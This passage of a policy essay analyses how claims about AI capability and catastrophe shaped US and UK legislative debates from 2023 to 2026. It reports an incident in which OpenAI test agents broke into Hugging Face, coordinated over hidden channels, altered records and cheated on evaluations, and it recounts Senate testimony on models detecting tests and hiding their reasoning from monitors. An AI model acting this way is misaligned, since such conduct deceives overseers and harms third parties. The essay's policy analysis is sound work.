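| Montgomery | AI is "just a tool" with many uses | Regulate risky uses and create no new agency |

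Marcus thought human-level AI might take 50 years and Altman thought much more capable systems were "maybe not super far" off, but they wanted similar agencies. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) used a common comparison for playing down AI, writing that language models work like the "auto-complete functions" on phones, though on a much larger and more complex scale. The comparison did not commit him to light regulation, since he asked later in the same document for licensing or registration of the most capable models.

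Talk of extinction had little effect on the hearing. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and Altman answered a question about jobs. Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear. Altman replied that the industry could do "significant harm to the world" but did not mention extinction.

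Talk of catastrophe did not draw attention away from present harms at this hearing. Only John Kennedy asked the witnesses to imagine AI killing everyone, as one of three hypotheses they should assume to be true. Josh Hawley's closing list of dangers was lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation and damage to elections. His office's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), emphasised elections and company liability. Near the end, Marcus remarked that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk".

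### What the licence was for

Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence. Altman agreed that his tools should need one, and both he and Marcus wanted an agency. When Montgomery objected, Graham said he couldn't understand how anyone could do without an agency for "the most transformative technology maybe ever". But a technology can transform society and still be poorly suited to licensing, and Graham's comparison left open which AI systems would need a licence.

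Two less dramatic questions were more productive. Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme covering something as vast as AI, and noted that Congress could require labels on generated images without one. Altman then explained that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for systems approaching artificial general intelligence. A viewer who had heard only his exchange with Graham could easily have thought that ChatGPT needed a licence immediately.

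Jon Ossoff asked how a law would define the systems it covered. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computation used to build a model, although Congress would have to lower the threshold as methods became more efficient. He preferred to define the covered systems by their abilities, such as changing a person's behaviour or beliefs, or helping to create new biological agents.

The first example, persuasion, doesn't fit what he had told Hirono. Marcus had already cited research in which existing chatbots changed users' opinions, so a threshold based on persuasion might have covered products already on sale. Blumenthal's subcommittee would have had to specify how much persuasion counted and how to measure it before anyone could apply the test.

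Marcus also corrected Senator Hawley, who had described a recent open letter as a call for a six-month halt to any further AI development. Marcus, who had signed the letter, said it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Hawley restated his question accordingly. But other senators soon went back to discussing a general pause. Blumenthal warned against "a flat stop sign", and Cory Booker said that nobody was going to pause.

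In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for AI legislation. The first of its five parts, as listed by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is licensing by an independent body. According to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), companies would have to register if they developed sophisticated models or models for high-risk situations. The first condition resembles Altman's proposal, and the second resembles Montgomery's. The framework would also let people sue, which Hawley had suggested at the hearing as an alternative to an agency ("Why don't we just let people sue you?").

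Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. A year later, the AGORA database of AI policies still listed the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* as not enacted.

The framework is decent evidence that an idea can pass from testimony into a draft, but weaker evidence that this happened because of frightening descriptions of AI. At least six senators at the hearing brought up Congress's failure to regulate social media, and several blamed Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. That failure gave them a strong reason to act early on AI, whether they thought it was a clever text predictor or the beginning of superintelligence.

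### Altman's second hearing

Two years later, Altman gave the Senate very different advice. At a Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025, he called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Asked whether the government's standards institute should set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it", but added that it could be helpful.

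Altman was no less impressed with AI than before. He told the committee that it would be "at least as big as the internet" and that more than 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. But in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) called artificial general intelligence "a weakly defined term", which is awkward for a regulatory proposal that had depended on AGI drawing near.

A lower estimate of AI's capability therefore can't explain Altman's change of position. Republicans had won the presidency and the Senate, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, wanted fewer rules. OpenAI was also a much larger business with more to lose from a delayed release. Altman may have concluded from two years of releases that the danger was more manageable, but he did not make that argument in his opening statement.

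Cruz's own speech shows that inflated talk about AI need not lead to strict laws. He called AI "a technology as transformative as the internet or even more so" and concluded that the United States needed light regulation to beat China. Someone else could use the same premise to argue for testing every model before release. The conclusion depends on whether the speaker is more afraid of the technology or of a rival getting it first.

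### How the House of Lords ranked the risks

Between the two Senate hearings, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee tried to be more systematic in *Large language models and generative AI*. The report begins with both camps, those who think the advances are "over-hyped" and those who fear machines that could outstrip human comprehension and control. The inquiry began in July 2023, heard dozens of witnesses, and looked three years ahead. That was a sensible horizon because a government can plan that far out and everyone can later check what happened.

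In its report, published in February 2024, the committee ranked dangers by severity and by how soon they might occur. The most immediate came from people using language models to make existing crimes, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, easier and cheaper. The committee thought a catastrophe that killed thousands of people in Britain and cost tens of billions of pounds was unlikely within three years, but did not rule it out. It thought it "almost certain" that no threat to human existence would emerge within three years, and "highly likely" that none would within ten.

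These judgements are much more useful to a minister than a choice between dismissing AI as autocomplete and predicting an apocalypse, because they distinguish fraud that is happening now from a disaster that might happen later. However, on the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means a chance of about 80% to 90%. Read that way, the committee's wording left a 10% to 20% chance of an existential threat within a decade, which is no lower than the median estimate in the surveys of AI researchers. The committee presumably meant a far smaller chance, since it also called such fears exaggerated.

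The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee complained that the government had become "too focused on a narrow view of AI safety" and said it should pay more attention to opportunities and near-term risks. Its reasons included the risk of falling behind competitors and depending on foreign technology companies (SCL, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024). The committee also warned that big companies might capture the regulators.

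The committee's argument was an institutional version of the distraction hypothesis, made by people who had studied the government closely. But the committee did not measure how much work on nearer harms the government had given up. It wanted a change of emphasis because it thought AI mattered a great deal and feared that Britain would miss the benefits, not because it thought the systems were weak. In a later debate, Lord Strasburger quoted the report's prediction of "epoch-defining changes" comparable to the invention of the internet (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

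The government replied in May 2024, and the Lords debated the report on November 21. According to Hansard, the new science minister, Lord Vallance, said it was probably the only debate he would take part in that mentioned exaflops, Eeyore and Tigger. By the time of the debate, a different party was in office and more than a quarter of the report's three-year forecast period had passed.

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The committee had asked for something similar, but the election, pressure for economic growth and the change of government in Washington could each have led to the same result.

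### California's vetoed bill and its successor

California came closest to enacting a law based on fears of AI catastrophe. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

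Supporters mostly made claims about what AI might do, while opponents focused on what the law would do. Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the bill, said in its press release *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the bill would protect the public from "the risk of extreme harm". CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered California's position. A legislator could accept both claims and still have to decide which mattered more.

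Some of the worst exaggeration concerned the bill itself rather than AI. The start-up investor Y Combinator warned that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their products. Wiener replied that the criminal penalty applied to people who deliberately lied to the state. Legislators still removed the penalty in August 2024.

The same round of amendments dropped a proposed new agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic had argued for these changes in detail. They are a clear example of a precise argument changing a bill's text, although the argument was about enforcement rather than AI's abilities, and it came from a company the bill would regulate.

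Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, but his veto message acknowledged the danger rather than relying on the deflationary framing. Newsom (2024) disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve" and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also wrote that AI's capabilities were growing at "an impressive pace".

His main technical objection was that size is a poor measure of danger. Smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous", so a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public false confidence. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large system's basic functions without considering whether anyone was using it for something risky. His point about size is a reasonable claim about capability. Altman had told Ossoff much the same in 2023, when he called computation the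 easiest measure but not necessarily the best.

The possible danger of small models is an incomplete reason for a veto, though, because a governor could instead ask for a broader bill. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's complaint that Newsom faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, several of which had lobbied against the bill.

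Newsom asked a group of experts to help design "workable guardrails". The group included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 it recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener built these recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

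SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so if the threshold had been Newsom's decisive objection to SB 1047, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. SB 53 differs mainly in putting a lighter burden on companies. The bill, which Anthropic endorsed, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it omits SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down and its special liability for catastrophic harm.

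The law is also more exact about what it is meant to prevent. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert help with making biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. Starting in 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year and recommend updates, which partly answers Newsom's complaint in 2024 that the law had to keep pace with the technology. The experts' report seems to have affected what the law contains, but the lighter duties are a simpler explanation for why he signed it.

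### The ten-year moratorium on state laws

SB 53 might never have become law if Congress had passed a proposal from earlier that year to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The House included the ban in President Trump's budget bill. At the May hearing, Cruz had cited as precedent a 1998 law that he described as a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes. The original moratorium lasted three years, and Congress extended it repeatedly. It also restricted state taxes, not state regulation of unsafe products.

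In the Senate, Cruz tied the ten-year ban to broadband money. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes an early version that involved $500 million in new internet funding. Altman had helped the case for the ban by telling Cruz, according to PBS, that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Early on July 1, 2025, after a compromise collapsed, senators voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

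The margin makes opposition look more solid than it was. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal, according to MeriTalk. The abandoned compromise, described by Inside Privacy, would have cut the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws. Cruz said it could have "passed easily" if Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had not backed out. Once it was clear the ban would lose, most senators had no reason to defend it on record, so the vote can't show how many of the 99 thought states should regulate AI.

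Federalism mattered a great deal. A majority of Republican governors signed a letter against the ban, and more than 260 state legislators signed another. Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators wanted to keep their states' existing AI laws and worried about the internet grants. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also lobbied against the ban.

Blackburn objected that the ban could let big technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". At the 2023 hearing she had questioned Altman about a program that could imitate Garth Brooks, and in 2024 Tennessee passed a law protecting musicians' voices from AI imitation. These concerns depend on AI's ability to copy a singer's voice, which nobody disputed, and not on whether AI understands anything or will ever become superintelligent.

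Claims about future capability played a smaller part. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the House bill without noticing the ban, then turned against it, partly because nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. That is a good argument even without predicting catastrophe, because the less anyone knows about a technology's next decade, the riskier it is to rule out new laws for the whole of it. After the vote, she put the constitutional reason first, writing, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now" (quoted in The Markup, 2025).

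### After GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and many users found it less impressive than they had expected. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the writer Cal Newport explained the disappointment by arguing that companies had relied on making models larger and training them on more text, that this had begun to bring diminishing returns, and that they had turned instead to further training on particular kinds of task. This was a fair description of the change in method, but it did not establish that the second method would also bring diminishing returns, and the mathematical results of the following year were evidence against that assumption.

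Two White House advisers drew broader conclusions. Sriram Krishnan wrote on X that the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who advised the president on AI and cryptocurrency, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

Sacks's argument, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), was narrower than that sentence. He said that people who feared AI had expected one model to improve itself, leave its competitors behind and become godlike, but that the leading models instead scored about the same, kept overtaking one another and were specialising in different things. He did not claim that AI had stopped improving, and added, "None of this is to gainsay the progress." Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that he also conceded the race "could change".

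Several companies had similar models in August 2025, which is good evidence that none had pulled far ahead of the others. But competitors can stay level while all of them advance quickly, so the similarity is poor evidence about what any of them would build next. Many people who worry about loss of control don't expect a single winner anyway. Fortune (2025) presented the post as a middle position between optimists and pessimists, but the post's opening sentence, the part most likely to be repeated, was not moderate.

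### Did the stalled-progress claim justify policy?

Disappointment with GPT-5 can't have inspired the original attempt to ban state AI laws, because the Senate rejected the ban five weeks before GPT-5 came out. Cruz had argued for the ban on the opposite ground, that AI was enormously important.

The claim fits better with the administration's policy of selling American AI abroad. Krishnan said in September that winning the race meant getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025). This strategy makes more sense if AI will remain an ordinary product in a competitive market. If the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, exporting the best chips looks much more dangerous.

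But the policy came before the claim. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told Cruz's committee in May that the race would depend on whose technology was "most broadly adopted in the rest of the world", and the administration had already announced that it would withdraw President Biden's restrictions on chip exports. Krishnan and Sacks may have used GPT-5's reception to defend a policy they already favoured. If so, the reception did not cause the policy, but it still affected the debate by giving them a reply to critics.

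By the autumn, Sacks was relying more on accusations about his opponents. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes him blaming public hostility to AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Sacks warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. A race for customers can still matter if progress has stalled, but the more urgent a speaker makes the race sound, the harder it is to maintain that AI has stopped improving.

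President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, after another attempt to pass a ban in Congress failed. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. States with laws that the administration considered onerous could also lose some broadband money. The administration's stated reasons were competition with rival countries, the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules, and a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that it argued might force models to give false answers. Some months earlier, an Improve the News summary of the case for a single federal standard had included a similar complaint about Democratic states.

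The order described AI as a technological revolution in its earliest days, which is nearly the opposite of arguing that progress had stalled. Officials did claim in the same months that progress had stalled, but on the public record they did not use that claim to justify overriding the states. It could have influenced them privately, since someone who thinks that dangerous AI is decades away has less reason to want California's law in force, but only drafts or private messages could show that. The simpler explanation is that the administration and its allies had wanted to override state laws since the spring.

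The arguments that defeated the July ban influenced the order. It directed advisers to draft a national law that would replace state rules but leave child-safety laws in place. Preserving those laws had been one of Blackburn's main demands. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

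## Congress and the New York City Council in autumn 2026

In the disputes of 2023 to 2025, people who feared loss of control had to argue mostly from forecasts, but by September 2026 they could also cite an actual event.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with about 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the attackers took between July 9 and July 13, an average of roughly 2.4 a minute.

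METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also tried to alter records to hide how they had completed their tasks. OpenAI said that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research prototype was mainly responsible. The incident therefore shows what such systems can do under those conditions, and the public versions may behave differently.

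In early September, six research groups said the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed websites to pass messages, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026).

### A resignation and its echoes

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, announced on X that he had quit. He wrote that the "people building AI earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that extinction could come within a few years. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

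Coxon made a claim about what AI developers believe, which surveys can partly check. Hubinger's estimate was similar to the chance that many researchers in AI Impacts' surveys had given to outcomes as bad as extinction, although Hubinger's covered only ten years. The word "could" also makes Coxon's claim easy to satisfy, since even someone who sees a 1% chance of AI killing everyone believes that it could.

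The following weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down, and Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year "given everything happening with safety". Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds AI models, agreed that development needed to slow.

### What members of Congress proposed

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action that week. Even 60 would be about 11% of the 535 members in both chambers. Solender's article describes lawmakers at the "concepts of a plan" stage and leaders in no hurry, although its headline describes a Congress "gripped by AI panic".

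Their proposals had little in common. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill to make developers build a human-operated "kill switch" into any AI system. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, presenting a bill on September 23 to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

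A kill switch stops agents only if somebody notices what they are doing and decides to press it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, later testified that OpenAI took days to find out about the July break-in. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, Senator Josh Hawley complained that testing had continued even after OpenAI detected the behaviour. If both are right, the switch would have failed at first because nobody had noticed the break-in, and later because OpenAI was unwilling to stop. The bill would work better with a duty to monitor agents and a rule about when to stop them.

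The Sanders–Casar bill would bar systems that surpass human cognition and performance. A writer in Common Dreams who sympathised with the aim objected that Congress should also regulate what agents may do in the real world, however intelligent they are. The objection is a good one, because agents can break into a company without being superintelligent. It would also be hard to decide whether a system that proves famous conjectures but miscounts coffee mugs falls under the ban. A supporter could reply that the ban is meant for a later and worse danger. That position is coherent, but it rests on a forecast that the break-in alone can't establish.

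### Doubts about the people giving the warnings

The prominent sceptics mostly asked what the speakers stood to gain, and hardly any argued that AI is autocomplete. Senator Ted Cruz saw "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to lock in their dominance and keep out competitors. Senator Rick Scott recalled that when he was governor of Florida, businesses that asked for regulation meant "I don't want any competition". Senator Ted Budd wondered whether AI companies were "generating their own demand for future security products". All three spoke to a reporter for Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026).

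The senators could hold these positions without having a low opinion of AI. Budd opposed a slowdown because China would not slow down, but he wanted companies to concentrate their engineering on safety. On the television programme The View earlier in the month, Cruz had pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". President Trump came closer to flat dismissal. He said he was not concerned about AI causing human extinction and called fears of AI a "hoax", but he also treated AI as a race that America had to win.

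Critics on the left shared the suspicion but drew a different conclusion. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of extinction "a highly convenient way" to avoid known harms, such as those from data centres and AI weapons. Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and support for banning AI in classrooms were growing. Experiments on individual readers have not supported this distraction hypothesis.

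*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) described the mood as "mass panic" and asked why Congress didn't simply use existing laws. Wimbish and Dayen suspected that the AI companies wanted a slowdown because they were spending money so fast. Rivals who each spend heavily to keep up with the others would all save money by agreeing to stop. Amodei had suggested allowing the biggest firms to coordinate, which would make them a cartel if they did it to protect profits.

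The top Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This is direct evidence, though from only one person, that a warning can lead a listener to discount the speaker. The same lawmaker still supported a select committee on AI, partly because it would save other members' staff from having to learn the subject.

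### When regulatory capture is a good argument

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests, for example by shutting out competitors. It is a real danger with AI because complying with a rule often costs a small firm about as much as a large one. If an outside safety review cost $10 million a year, it would take 20% of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million a year, but only 0.015% of the revenue of Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was about $65 billion in September.

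The argument applies much better to some people and measures than to others. Cruz's remark about giant companies does not explain the behaviour of Coxon, who had given up a financial interest in Anthropic. A ban on superintelligence would restrict the leading companies most, because they are trying to build it. Mandatory reviews of every product would fit Cruz's description better, and a legislator could address that concern by exempting small models, as California did.

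A speaker's motives are also weak evidence of whether a warning is true. A locksmith who profits from the fear of burglars can still be right about the risk. When a speaker profits from a warning, there is reason to ask for evidence from someone who doesn't, and METR and Redwood had already supplied some evidence about the break-in.

Kokotajlo told the Senate that if companies really slow down, progress towards automating AI research will visibly slow, and people will know that the promises were not regulatory capture or "safetywashing" (safety talk for appearances). This test can expose empty promises but not capture, because a cartel would also slow progress. Prices would be a better guide to capture. Kokotajlo expected a slowdown in research to free computing power and lower prices for consumers, whereas colluding firms would try to raise them.

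### The Senate hearing of September 30

Hawley chaired the subcommittee hearing, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He said Altman had declined an invitation. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived the Friday before. None of the five witnesses worked for a company that builds the leading models.

Chris Painter, METR's president, began his written statement by saying that policymakers need facts about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He told the senators how many agents and messages were involved and that the attack was an offshoot of a larger effort. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to conceal it. Someone who finds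 the idea of extinction from AI absurd can accept all of this and still want new rules.

Kokotajlo argued about the future in steps that a listener could check separately. His spoken statement, published in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), begins by observing that AI already writes almost all the code at the leading companies. The companies are now trying to automate the rest of AI research, and he guessed that their chance of succeeding by the end of 2028 was "about 50%". If they did, they would have groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the group that attacked Hugging Face, and people would depend on the agents' own explanations to know what was happening.

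He gave three reasons why people might not notice such agents pursuing their own goals. AI systems increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Their written reasoning, which researchers read to see what they are doing, is becoming less informative. They are also getting better at hacking, and so at hiding what they have done. The July agents had received "reasonable-looking scores" on tests of whether their behaviour matched their developers' wishes.

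His first reason led to the statement's boldest claim, that behaviour in tests would soon provide "almost no evidence" about behaviour in new situations. One group of agents with misleading scores shows that the tests can fail, but not that they are nearly worthless. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research gave some support for the second reason. When Gallego asked how soon AI systems would communicate in ways people can't read, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." He said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English and had no reliable way to monitor that.

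Kokotajlo recommended far more openness, since METR had been able to examine only one of several incidents and had six days on OpenAI's premises. This recommendation follows directly from the evidence, whatever one thinks of his forecast. He also recommended reducing the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for research and development from around half to, for example, 10%. This would cut research computing by four fifths at first, but if a company's total computing power doubled every year, its research computing would return to the original level after about 2.3 years (log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3). Congress would need to lower the share again or have a better policy ready by then.

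The law professor Paul Ohm addressed a narrower problem, which was that hacking laws generally require proof of intent, a test that fits people better than software. He wanted Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Victims would then have to show only that the developer's agent caused the harm, and not, as in ordinary negligence law, that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Ohm thought existing consumer and product laws might cover some cases, as Wimbish and Dayen had argued, but expected "a lot of confusing case law" without a new statute.

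Hawley summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it", which suggested that victims could win compensation more easily than his bill would allow. The phrase fairly describes strict liability, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that the bill would make companies liable for reckless design. Recklessness is usually harder to prove than negligence, because the victim must show that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

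Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos gave the most modest testimony, and perhaps the most useful to anyone running a water company. He said AI was not necessarily inventing new attacks on industrial systems but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". At a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system directed an attacker towards the controls and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had taken the inexpensive precaution of changing its default passwords. Gaudette's account fits neither the deflationary nor the inflationary framing.

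Several senators were more worried about China than about whether the witnesses were right. Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy. Like Cruz's argument in 2025, neither of these depends on AI being weak.

### The New York hearing of October 5

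Five days later the New York City Council questioned former AI researchers and company staff at its first hearing before all 51 members since 2022. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Coxon came voluntarily. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena. SpaceXAI also received a subpoena but did not attend.

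Most of the headlines came from one sentence of Coxon's. He said that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in extinction. He gave no probability for extinction itself. Stan's (2026) headline, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, quoted the first claim, while BKReader's, *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*, quoted the second. A person who saw both could easily and mistakenly conclude that Coxon said extinction was more likely than not.

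The former employees were most informative about what they had seen themselves. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore" (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). Turner, who puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", said he sent Google DeepMind's leadership 25 pages of proposed limits on a Pentagon contract. Google signed the contract while its policy executives were still reviewing his proposals. His account is evidence of how one company makes decisions and a reason to distrust voluntary safeguards, but it does little to justify putting the chance of a takeover at one in three rather than one in thirty.

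Council Speaker Julie Menin asked the company representatives to quantify the worst-case risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answered, "I don't know", and said it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best". Meta's Shane Cahill did not have a "precise quantifiable framework" available, and the representatives of Anthropic and Google gave no figure either. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Logan Graham welcoming "smart regulation".

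Dwyer had a point, because Menin's question named neither an event nor a period, and any single number would have been easy to misread. But Dwyer also said companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. If even 1% is unacceptable, this rule commits OpenAI to being able to argue that the risk from its next model is well below 1%. Menin could have asked to see that argument. The council would have learned more from it than from a percentage, because outside experts could look for its weak points.

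### Different numbers for different events

Reporters and politicians often quoted these probabilities together, although they answer different questions.

| Speaker | Event | Chance | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, on X | AI kills everyone | "could" | End of the decade |
| Hubinger, on X | AI kills everyone | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| Kokotajlo, Senate | Companies automate AI research | About 50% | End of 2028 |
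| Hobbhahn, Senate | Companies develop fully automated AI researchers | "could" | Within two years |
| Coxon, New York | Humanity loses control | More than 50% | No date |
| Turner | AI takes over | Roughly one in three | No date |
| Dwyer and Cahill, New York | Catastrophe | No figure | No date |

Kokotajlo's 50% is the easiest figure to misuse, because it is a forecast about automating research, not about disaster. The chance of disaster by this route is that 50% multiplied by the chance that automation leads to loss of control, so it would be 5% if the latter were 10%, and 30% if it were 60%. Most of the policy dispute is about whether automation would lead to loss of control, which his spoken statement argued for without estimating the probability.

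His forecast is still the best of the group in one respect, because people will be able to check it in a little over two years. That result alone won't be much evidence about his judgement, since a 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not the event happens. Coxon's "more likely than not" has no deadline, so it can't be shown wrong while humanity keeps control.

### Bills and the midterm elections

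The hearings led to proposals more quickly than to laws. On September 29, the day before the Senate hearing, Trump met AI executives at the White House, and they signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding". On October 1, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced their liability bill, which covers both developers and operators of agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were also promoting a bill for the Department of Energy to test advanced AI. That bill lists loss of control as a danger alongside damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market, so at least in this bill, concern about catastrophe did not exclude present harms.

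The congressional schedule alone ruled out quick action on Sanders and Casar's bill, because the House was due to start a six-week recess before they presented it. By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one about electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

The New York City Council was considering ten bills. According to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, the main one would let businesses sell or use an AI system in the city only if an outside party had validated it and it had a kill switch. Others would reward whistleblowers and require city contractors to report safety incidents within 24 hours. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so a rule about products on sale in New York might not have applied to them. Hobbhahn's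 proposal to the Senate fits the July incident better because it calls for independent evaluation while companies develop models and use them internally.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. In September many of them had talked about tackling AI in 2027 if they won a majority, Solender reported, and Representative Joe Morelle wanted it to be one of the next Congress's top priorities. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, had not yet decided whether to pursue the select committee. Any bill they pass will need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

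On September 29, an advocacy group sued OpenAI over the break-in. California sued on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards. OpenAI called the first suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. These cases will show whether existing laws are enough, as Wimbish and Dayen argued.

### Accurate alarm or distortion?

Coxon's post contained no new evidence about AI. Hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement about the danger in 2023, and surveys had recorded similar fears for years. On a strict reading, the rush of calls for action looks like distortion, because it followed a vivid post rather than new evidence.

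But this assumes lawmakers had been paying about the right amount of attention beforehand. If the July break-in already justified hearings and new rules, and most members of Congress had overlooked it, then the post brought their attention closer to what the evidence supported. Some senators were evidently following the matter anyway. Hawley's letter about the break-in, with 16 questions for OpenAI, was public by September 10, and he had favoured letting people sue AI companies since 2023. Coxon therefore shouldn't be credited with everything that followed.

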